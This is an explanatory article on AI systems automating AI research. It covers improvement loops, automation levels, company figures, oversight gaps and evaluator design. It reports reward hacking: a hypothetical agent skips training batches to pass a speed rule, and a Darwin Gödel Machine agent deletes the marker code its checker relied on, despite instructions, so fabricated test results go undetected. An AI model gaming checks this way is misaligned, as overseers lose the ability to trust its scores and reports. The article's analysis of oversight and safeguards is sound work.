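# How human oversight roles change when AI systems generate their own improvements

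## What it means for an AI system to generate its own improvements

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and development (R&D) that produces better AI systems. Companies that build the most advanced models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now hand a growing share of the work on the next model to the current one. Most of it goes to agents, which are AI models that act on a computer over many steps: they write and run code, launch experiments and repair the software on which the experiments run. In some projects AI systems also propose and test ideas of their own, although people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026. (The institute is the British government's body for testing advanced AI.)

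More capable AI can do more research, and more research can produce more capable AI. The AI Security Institute uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for the full automation of this loop, with no need for human intervention. The idea goes back to the early computer scientist I. J. Good, who argued in an essay written in 1964 and published in 1965 that the first smarter-than-human machine would bring an "intelligence explosion" (Toner, Beers et al., *When AI Builds AI*, 2026). The institute warns that faster progress could outpace the people who measure what new models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. As AI systems take on more of the work, each generation also has more influence on the next, so a flaw in one model can pass to its successor.

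### One turn of the improvement loop

In a hypothetical example, a company's training program is software that feeds text to a model in batches and adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch so that its predictions get slightly better. A full training run takes 100 hours. An engineer wants to shorten it and has a trial version that takes 60 minutes.

The engineer sets the goal of shortening the running time without raising the model's error on a set of test texts. An agent measures where the time goes, finds that the processors sit idle while the next batch loads from disk, and proposes loading each batch while the processors are still working on the previous one. It builds the change by editing the code, running it and fixing a crash. The change then goes to an evaluator, which is the test, score or judge that decides whether a change counts as an improvement. Here the evaluator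 is a script that runs the trial and reports 51 minutes with the error unchanged. The engineer can then read the code and decide whether to keep the change, or leave that decision to a rule such as "keep anything that is faster and no less accurate".

The new version becomes the starting point for the next cycle. Suppose the agent's second change cuts the trial's time by a further 10%, to 45.9 minutes. If the savings carry over to full size, a run that originally took 100 hours would take 76.5. The improvement loop is this repeated cycle of setting a goal, proposing a change, building it, scoring it, and keeping or discarding it.

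On its third turn the agent proposes to skip every fifth batch. This shortens the trial to about 37 minutes, and the error hardly changes in so short a test, so the proposal meets the rule for acceptance. But a model trained this way gets a fifth less data, which the engineer never wanted. This is reward hacking, which means scoring high on an evaluator without producing the result its authors intended. A held-out test, which the improving system cannot see or optimise against, might expose the problem.

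Programmers have tuned software in this way for decades. This example is self-improvement because the program being tuned trains the successor to the model that runs the agent. Every hour saved frees processors for more training or experiments, and the successor then works on the next round of changes.

### What the system can change

The improvement logic of an AI system is everything that someone could change to improve the system or its successor. It includes the code that trains and runs the model, the training data, the training method, and the scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around the model, which consists of the instructions the model receives, the tools it can call, and the notes it carries from one step to the next.

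AI systems can now change all of these, though with very uneven success. They are most useful for code. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, list software engineering for AI research and dataset creation among the tasks that AI can already perform. Scaffolding consists of code and written instructions, so an agent that can write research code can also rewrite scaffolding. Such changes take effect immediately, without new training.

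At a workshop on which Toner and colleagues report, an employee of a leading AI company said he had used its in-house AI tools to produce roughly a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made himself. These environments are practice tasks with automatic scoring on which a model trains. Companies also use language models as judges, at very large scale, to filter training data and grade solutions. An AI system may therefore write a training task, attempt it and grade the attempt.

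Improving the training method is harder. Owen and Bye tested whether agents could invent a technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of processor time, and the best agent achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The gap between coding an idea and coming up with one was wide in this test, but these are early results on a single technique, and agents might have done better or worse on another.

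The evaluator is also part of the improvement logic, in the sense that a better test leads to better models. It is the part people have most reason to keep out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can edit the script that scores its work can get a high score much more easily that way than by making the training program faster.

### Tool, bounded loop and full self-improvement

People use the phrase "AI that improves itself" for arrangements that leave humans very different amounts of work. The table shows who performs each step of the improvement loop in three of these arrangements.

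| Step | AI as a tool | Loop inside human limits | Full RSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the goal | A person | A person | The AI system |
| Propose a change | A person, sometimes with AI suggestions | Agents | The AI system |
| Build it | A person and an AI model together | Agents | The AI system |
| Score it | A person runs the evaluator | The evaluator that people chose runs automatically | An evaluator that the AI system chose or built |
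| Keep or discard it | A person | A rule that people wrote, or a person at the end | The AI system |

When AI serves as a tool, the engineer in the example finds the idle processors, asks an agent to write the new loading code and reads the result. Anthropic found a similar division of labour when it analysed how people work with its Claude models. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Toner and colleagues report that some observers regard this as mundane and compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Others see in it the early stages of Good's feedback loop. Both descriptions can be true of the same work, since a good tool for programmers also helps them build the next tool faster.

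In a loop inside human limits, people set the goal, the evaluator, the computing budget and the agent's permissions, and the agent then runs many iterations without human intervention. The engineer might start it in the evening and find forty attempts and six accepted changes in the morning. Such loops exist. Owen and Bye list open-ended optimisation of a defined metric among current abilities, with the open-source project autoresearch as their example. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI set as a goal falls somewhere between a tool and a loop of this kind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has reached this goal, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

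No company has reached full recursive self-improvement (RSI), and whether RSI will arrive at all is disputed. In September OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", where "aligned" means that the systems follow human intentions. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). In late November OpenAI still maintained that humans are "central to AI development" (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

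Part of that dispute comes from loose definitions. Kahn describes RSI as needing "little human intervention", while the AI Security Institute's definition leaves no need for any. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) offers a definition that could in principle be measured. It counts AI R&D as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on the relevant benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) would slow by less than 25%. Cotra admits that the threshold is arbitrary, and also defines an earlier milestone, "adequacy", reached when removing the staff would first reduce output by less than 100%. A company whose models would keep improving at a tenth of the old pace without those staff would have passed adequacy. It would arguably meet the institute's definition too, since progress would no longer need a human, but it would be far from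 Cotra's full automation.

None of these definitions requires people to leave the process. A company could pass Cotra's test and still keep all its reviewers, but progress would no longer depend on their work. The company would have to choose to continue that work despite the expense and the slower progress.

### Epoch AI's levels and phases

A finer scale helps distinguish the many possible systems between "tool" and "full RSI". In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI proposed one in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*. The paper is modelled on O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations in the US economy by their tasks. O*NET's closest entry to an AI researcher contains tasks as vague as analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", so Epoch AI drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates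 it. The labels AL0 to AL5, for "automation level", are shorthand for those ratings.

| Level | Epoch AI's term | Division of work | In the training-program example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing | The engineer finds and fixes the delay alone |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then, and the work stays as it was | The engineer looks up a command with a chatbot |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | A model completes code that the engineer has planned |
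| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | An agent writes the new loader; the engineer chose the idea and runs the trial |
| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | An agent goes from "make this faster" to a tested change; the engineer approves it |
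| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the delay, fixes it and adopts the fix |

The levels apply to single tasks, so a company is at different levels for different tasks. Udinmwen reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. An average across tasks would hide this difference. More seriously, it could hide a bottleneck. If every change has to pass through one task at AL2, the whole process moves at the speed of the person doing that task. Epoch AI itself calls the ratings quite subjective and notes that nobody yet knows which tasks AI would have to take over for progress to accelerate sharply.

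Epoch AI groups the tasks into six phases. In the wording that OpenAI uses when it applies the taxonomy to its own agents, they are:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training runs and tests, hardware, and the serving of models to users
- Analyse: experiments, models, deployment and outside work
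- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

The phases cover more of the work than the loop does. Before anyone asks an agent to speed up the training program, someone has to decide to spend the week on speed and leave better data for later. Coming up with the idea of loading batches early is part of the design phase, writing the new code is part of the build phase, and timing a trial is part of the run phase. Someone then has to analyse whether the nine minutes saved in a trial matter for a 100-hour run, and tell the team that owns the program.

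Toner and colleagues divide the work more roughly, by occupation. Research scientists form hypotheses, choose among ideas and allocate computing power, while research engineers write code, watch experiments and fix bugs. AI appears to provide the most value so far in the engineers' work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that most benchmarks measure software engineering and have little to do with generating or ranking research ideas. A rising score is therefore weak evidence about the decide phase. Epoch AI cautions that its own list describes research as humans now do it, and that future AI systems may make progress in very different ways.

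### Where the human tasks sit

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI R&D as both understanding the process and exercising informed control over it to produce the desired results. They expect that, as AI does more of the work, people may shift towards verifying that experiments were properly designed and run. This verification can happen at several distinct points in the improvement loop.

Setting objectives comes before the first turn. In the example, the objective was one sentence about time and error, and it omitted the requirement that the program use all the data.

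Review is the check of a proposed change after the evaluator scores it and before it is adopted. A reviewer who reads the third change will see that it skips batches, whatever score the evaluator gives it. Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic as its Claude models generate more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (June 2026).

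An audit takes place after the loop has stopped and checks a finished result or model against the claims made for it. Here the auditor would run the full training twice, once with the old program and once with the new, to check whether training time fell from 100 hours to 76.5. A stress test also examines the finished program, but under conditions chosen to expose hidden failures. The tester might slow the disk down and count the batches to see whether the new loader drops data when it falls behind.

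Supervision continues for as long as the agents are working in the loop. A person, or monitoring software that alerts a person, watches each agent and stops it if it tries to edit the evaluator or use processors outside its allotment.

The loop can produce changes faster than people can check them. If each of the six changes accepted overnight needs an hour of careful reading, reviewing them takes most of the engineer's next day. Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight AI R&D needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". Automation could narrow this gap by freeing researchers from routine work, and because agents leave far more complete records than human colleagues do. It could also widen the gap by increasing the volume of output to check, and because people who no longer write the code lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors in it. Anthropic's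 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* accordingly pairs a measure of how much AI R&D is done by AI with one of how well the agents' actions are overseen. Chan and colleagues note that even a company with enough qualified reviewers may leave a gap by skipping checks out of negligence or to save money.

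## Which work people have handed over and which they have kept

The most detailed figures on how AI researchers share their work with agents come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company measured its own staff, mostly from internal logs, and often used an AI model to classify the logs' contents. The figures variously measure lines of code, hours of running time, completed tasks, and how much direction each task needed, but they show the same broad division of work. Agents write most of the code and do a growing part of the work of running and repairing experiments, while people still decide what to work on and which results to believe.

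Google has released less, and comparable figures for Meta or the Chinese laboratories do not appear to be public. The evidence is therefore mainly about two American companies that sell these tools, and other laboratories may divide the work differently.

### Writing code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase in May. Before Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure covers only code that reaches production, and company leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Anthropic calls the 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and other software generated some of the remaining lines.

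The share of code lines an agent wrote is weak evidence about who was in charge. In the example of the slow training program, the agent writes 100% of the new loading code both when the engineer chooses the idea and reads every line (AL3) and when the agent notices and fixes the delay while the engineer is asleep (AL5).

EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that in April Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI-generated share of new code at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code. This figure has the same limit, because it covers Google's new code in general and so is poor evidence about the team that builds its AI models.

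Anthropic also found that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been flat for four years before it began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. It climbed faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and that a factor of eight "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but no company would have assigned someone to them for that long.

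Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has tried to work out what the factor of eight implies for research, starting with the most that faster coding could add to output. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the day writing code and half on everything else a change needs, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. If each change still needs as much of that other work, then even instant code can at most double output. Output could rise eightfold only if the other work had taken at most an eighth of the day. Otherwise the other work must have become faster too, or the additional code must be worth less. One reader told Kwa, as an example of the latter, that faster coding let their team test more product ideas, but the team found good ones about as often as before. Kwa adds that some of his METR colleagues disagree with his model.

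Measures that come closer to research progress give smaller numbers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model increased their output fourfold compared with having no AI. The company thought the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) raised serious objections to an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, including its small sample, its coarse questions and the difficulty people have in estimating such gains. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports a later METR estimate of similar size, which found the company's models improving at about twice the pace of a year earlier.

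### Running experiments and repairing them

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases and measured it in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs.

Changes in staff behavior also support this, without relying on an AI model's classification. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with a broken experiment. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions.

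The agents' success rate is harder to establish. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude found the debugging option responsible by testing one setting at a time, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. It took about two hours to do work that would have taken a person two to three days.

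A Claude model produced the 76% figure by reading records of the sessions. It counted a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Any mistakes that both this model and the agent fail to notice would inflate the score. The success rate also depends on which tasks engineers choose to delegate. If they learn which problems Claude handles badly and keep those for themselves, the rate rises even if the model hasn't improved. The rate understates improvement if they start delegating harder problems.

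OpenAI also used an AI agent to classify sessions, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. If agents completed 60 out of 100 such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30 without help. OpenAI would count all 60 as successes, while Anthropic would exclude any in which the intervention was a correction. The two companies' success rates are therefore not comparable, and the rate of unaided success is needed to tell how much work people have handed over.

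Agents do best when someone has set the goal and the measure of success in advance. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speedup. This comparison with people on the same code is more informative than the speedups alone, which depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so nobody should expect a real training run to become 52 times faster.

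### Choosing problems and designing experiments

High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August. This fits the view that people have kept the choice of direction, but planning takes so few tokens that its share would look small even if agents were choosing the direction. An agent that writes 200 words advising a team to drop a project, and then 20,000 words of code for the replacement, has devoted about 1% of its output to planning, though the advice may matter more than the code.

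OpenAI says explicitly that people set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, as they did in July when the company paused part of its training. This leaves open how much an agent's recommendations shape those decisions, since a researcher who accepted every recommendation would still formally have the final say.

The handover has gone further in experiment design. In April Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents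 proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

Tom's Hardware reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's June article a "bait and switch" because it showed faster coding under human direction, not a system that improves itself. Anthropic describes the division of work in similar terms. The company says that Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals, although it also sees early signs that the model's research judgement is improving.

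Google DeepMind has gone further in handing over choices, at least in part of its work. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents there control some of the laboratory's computing budget, and that they choose and run experiments with it for the next Gemini model. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Gemini, said this on the company's podcast in November. The company has not disclosed how much of the budget the agents control or which experiments they run, so this could be a small trial or a substantial part of the Gemini programme. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu has also named recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a major factor in the laboratory's progress. In that article, the term refers to AI systems that help scientists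 design, train and debug the next models, which is much less than full RSI. Kavukcuoglu said on the podcast that full RSI was still far away.

OpenAI's two public milestones also differ mainly in who chooses the research question. In autumn 2025, the company set a goal of building an "automated research intern", and it judges by its own measurements that it has met that goal. The intern works under human direction, so a system can qualify even if people must often step in. The intervention figure covers tasks of four to eight hours and does not measure how much help the intern needs with tasks that would take a person days.

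According to Kahn, the automated AI researcher planned for March 2028 could set its own research questions. People would then hand over much of the decide phase, where OpenAI's agents have so far contributed least. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the main difficulty is reaching automated research in a way that keeps people part of the process, rather than simply reaching it.

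### Hours of agent time

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August ratio to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. The agent total includes agents that run in parallel and the subagents that other agents start.

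The figure measures running time, which is an input to research, although Kahn described it as more than three days of "research output" for every day that the humans work. If a researcher starts four agents and each runs for 6.2 hours, the ratio is 3.1 whether all four produce something useful or all four spend the day on a bad idea. If a new model did the same work in half the time, the ratio would fall to 1.55 even though research had become faster.

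Individual use also varies widely around the average. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August. That ratio is about twice OpenAI's, but the two aren't directly comparable because Anthropic's covers interactive agents and employees in general, while OpenAI's covers only the research organisation and includes subagents.

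The number of experiments is somewhat closer to a measure of output. In August, experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The number rose as coding agents spread, but the company's computing power also grew considerably over the period, which allows more experiments with or without agents.

### How much of the work Claude leads

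In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which applies Epoch AI's levels to the company's own work. Anthropic found that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February. None of the work was fully autonomous, so in the other 74%, AI worked under close human direction, helped with parts, or played little or no role.

"Leads" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes moving from "collaborates" to "leads" as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Epoch AI's definition of AL4 requires less. An agent that turns the request "make this faster" into a tested change has led that task, even though it had no say in whether to work on speed, so the 26% is not the share of research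 directions that Claude chose.

To produce the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks and rated them on the scale. Sampling error should be small, since even 2,000 randomly drawn tasks would be enough to estimate a share of 26% to within about two percentage points. The ratings are more doubtful, because Claude did most of them. If Claude wrongly rated as AL4 one in ten of the tasks that belonged at a lower level, and made no mistakes in the other direction, a true share of about 18% would appear as 26%. A larger sample would not correct this error.

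The February figure limits that suspicion. If Claude had mistakenly promoted one task in ten, the February share would have been about 10%, but Anthropic reported less than 1%. This reasoning holds only if Claude applied the same standard to both months and the newer sessions are no easier to misjudge. Under those conditions, the evidence supports the steep rise better than the exact level.

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams so that they can monitor measures of this kind. The evaluators could test the ratings by rating a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

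METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October, though to answer a different question. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR concluded that AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. This agrees with the index's finding that no work is fully autonomous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

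### A researcher's day

The table compares a typical researcher of 2023 with a heavy user of agents in autumn 2026. Both are composites based on the companies' descriptions.

| Phase | 2023 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Chooses a question with colleagues | Still chooses, from more ideas than the team can pursue |
| Design | Plans the experiment step by step | States a goal and often leaves the method to an agent |
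| Build | Writes the code, perhaps pasting in a few lines from a chatbot | Directs agents that write nearly all of it, and reviews the result |
| Run | Starts a run, watches it and looks into each crash | Has several agents at work at once, some of them watching runs and tracing crashes |
| Analyse | Interprets results from an experiment built by hand | Judges which of the agents' results to trust |
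| Communicate | Asks a colleague for help with a script | Asks an agent first |

The change was under way well before the 2026 figures. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, conducted 53 interviews, and found that AI was radically changing software developers' work. By May 2026 one employee had written no code for about five months. Another described the small favours that colleagues used to do for one another, such as getting a script to run. This employee wrote that Claude is faster and leaves nobody owing a favour, but that each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". Staff still work together, however, and *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* (Hale, 2026) reports that they now spend more time in meetings.

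Much of the time that agents save goes into keeping track of them. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. In response, employees do what the researchers call "meta-work", which includes building tools that show what the agents are doing and monitoring the chains of tasks that agents pass to one another. Some employees find the new arrangement disorienting. One described days when everything works and nothing they do seems to matter, and other days when everything breaks and they no longer understand what they have been working on.

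## Setting the objective and the measure of success

An engineer who speeds up a training program by hand would hardly do it by throwing away a fifth of the data, and so needs no rule against it. An agent that works through forty attempts overnight has only the objective someone gave it and the score that comes back after each attempt. Whoever starts such a loop has to settle in advance a good deal that used to go without saying. The decisions come roughly in this order:

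- which problem to work on
- how to state the goal and its limits
- how the evaluator measures success
- which parts the agent may not change
- which test to hold out
- what rule decides whether a change stays

### Autoresearch, a complete loop in three files

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), an improvement loop small enough for one person to read in full. It has three main files.

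| File | What it contains | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| program.md | Instructions to the agent, in ordinary English | The person |
| train.py | The model and the program that trains it | The agent |
| prepare.py | The data, the evaluator and the fixed settings | Nobody |

The agent edits the training program, trains a small language model for five minutes and measures its bits per byte. This is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of a set of test texts, so a lower number means better prediction. If the number falls, the agent keeps the change and builds on it in the next attempt; otherwise it discards the change. The loop makes about twelve attempts an hour, so a person who starts it in the evening has roughly a hundred results by morning.

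Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent made 700 attempts during Karpathy's own two-day run and found 20 changes that helped. Together they cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Kahn adds that this isn't quite self-improvement, because the agent was tuning a much smaller and weaker model than the one it ran on. Programmers soon adapted the loop to other agents and tasks, and *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) traces much of the current work on automated research back to it.

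Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that automatically search for better model designs and settings. He replied that those methods were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. The freedom to write arbitrary code also makes the objective harder to write. An agent that can rewrite the whole training program has many more ways than a search over ten settings to improve a score without doing what its author wanted.

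### Choosing a problem and stating the goal

Karpathy's condition for giving a problem to agents is that someone can score attempts efficiently, either directly or with a proxy such as the result of training a smaller model. Training speed easily meets this condition, but whether a model would deceive its users in untested situations does not.

When a score is easy to compute, agents can work unattended, and people can judge the outcome without following every step. The danger is that a company drifts towards working only on problems whose results it can measure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues are more hopeful in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, their account of Anthropic's April project. They think that handing well-specified problems to agents leaves researchers more time for vague and risky ones. The benefit depends on researchers spending the time that way.

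A substitute is useful only as far as it predicts the result that matters. Autoresearch is a cut-down version of nanochat, Karpathy's larger project for training small language models, and nanochat's *Leaderboard* notes describe a setting that did not carry over from one model size to another. The project had chosen its batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment, on a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model trained better with batches twice as large. Anyone who tunes a small model to save money therefore has to budget for a check at the larger size.

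The goal can be a single number, a number with limits attached, or a weighted sum of several numbers. A single number makes every decision automatic, but anything it leaves out may get worse without affecting the score. In a weighted sum, a gain in one quantity can offset a loss in another. Suppose the engineer with the slow training program awards one point for each percent of time saved and deducts two for each percent of added error. Skipping every fifth batch saves about 20% of the time and adds perhaps half a percent of error in a short trial, so it earns 19 points. A limit such as "every batch goes through training exactly once" rules the change out however much time it saves. Limits are therefore suited to requirements that the engineer would not give up for any saving, while a weighted sum works for quantities she is willing to trade against each other.

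People also have to decide how much of the method to prescribe. In Wen and colleagues' development runs, agents did worse with a fixed sequence of steps (propose, plan, test, train, analyse) than with no prescribed workflow, because the sequence pushed them into full training before they had tested the assumption behind an idea. The team did not confirm this at full scale. Broad direction did help. Nine agents that each started from a different, loosely worded research direction reached higher scores in less time than nine agents without one, which soon converged on a few approaches. As long as AI systems do not set the objectives themselves, giving agents different broad directions seems a better use of a researcher's time than writing a detailed procedure.

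### Building the evaluator

The designer of an evaluator has to trade accuracy against the time and compute each test takes. Karpathy chose five minutes of training for every attempt, whatever the agent had changed. This puts large and small models on equal terms and prevents the agent from raising its score by training for longer. But it also favours changes that help early, so a method that learns slowly at first and overtakes the others after an hour would always lose. The result also depends on the hardware, so people with different processors can't compare their scores.

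The evaluator may be a script, a language model acting as judge, or a person. A script applies the same test every time and anyone can read it, but many goals can't be tested by a script. A judge model can grade an explanation or a research plan, but agents may learn to get high grades without doing better work. People can recognise a result that meets the wording of the goal but misses its purpose, but nobody can carefully grade a hundred attempts a night. One workable compromise is to have a script screen the attempts and a person review the few that pass. Nanochat does something like this. An entry has to beat the record, and Karpathy also weighs the gain against how much it complicates the code and considers whether it would work for models of other sizes.

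Every evaluator is also noisy to some degree. Nanochat's main contest is to train, in the shortest time, a model that beats OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which has a combined score of 0.2565 on 22 tests. Karpathy ran one version of the program seven times without changing anything, and the scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677. The average was 0.2571, just above GPT-2's score, but three of the seven runs scored below GPT-2, so a single run could have suggested either that the program beats GPT-2 or that it doesn't.

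Bits per byte varies much less between runs than capability scores do, which is a reason to use it to guide an improvement loop. But people care about what a model can do and only indirectly about how well it predicts text. An agent can therefore optimize bits per byte while a person occasionally checks that capability scores still improve as it falls.

### What the agent may not change

A side experiment in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) was an early demonstration of why this decision matters. The paper describes a coding agent that edits its own scaffolding, takes a programming test and adds the new version to an archive from which later versions can branch. In the main experiment, 80 rounds of this raised the share of problems the agent solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, from 20% to 50%. The best version also scored 28.9% on a second programming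 test not used for selection, compared with 14.2% for the starting version.

The researchers then gave the system a different goal. The agent's language model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result, including a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. To catch this, they had the agent's software add special markers to the record of each real command. If those markers appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating a command, and the score went down.

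One version of the agent scored 1.67 out of 2, partly by deleting invented results from its output. Another reached the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers the checker looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the checker could no longer detect them. The problem was not visible in the score, but the researchers could see what had happened because the archive stored the code change behind every version.

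Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agent, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they did not. But the functions relied on markers in code that the agent could still rewrite. A designer has to protect everything the score depends on, including the records that go into it.

Some protections are stronger than others. The words "do not modify" beside the evaluation file in autoresearch are an instruction, which takes almost no effort to write and is enough as long as the agent obeys. A technical barrier takes more work. In the training-program example, the engineer could run the clock and a batch counter on a separate machine that the agent can't reach. Wen and colleagues also used a technical barrier, removing all correct answers from the agents' working environment and having the agents send predictions to a remote service that returned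 only a score.

The drawback of a locked evaluator is that the agent cannot repair it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which an AI agent rewrites the code of a research agent. One of its test tasks had a faulty scoring script that crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed. The system added a patch so that one failure no longer stopped the whole evaluation. The patch fixed a real fault, but an agent with enough access to repair its own evaluation may also have enough to distort it. The engineer can get most of the benefit by letting the agent report faults and having a person repair them.

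### What a held-out test catches

An agent needs feedback to improve anything, and it can optimise against whatever feedback it gets. The usual precaution is to split the test material in two. The agent sees its score on one part while it works, and its score on the other determines whether a change is kept.

AIDE² runs one loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, and sees a public score after each attempt. When its budget runs out, it submits one solution, which the system scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over all tasks. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code, and the system keeps the rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. Every version gets the same budget in dollars, so none can earn a better grade by spending more.

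In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Across this run and two others, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current version on the public score. A loop with only a public score would probably have accepted many of them, which is fairly direct evidence that the private test worked as intended.

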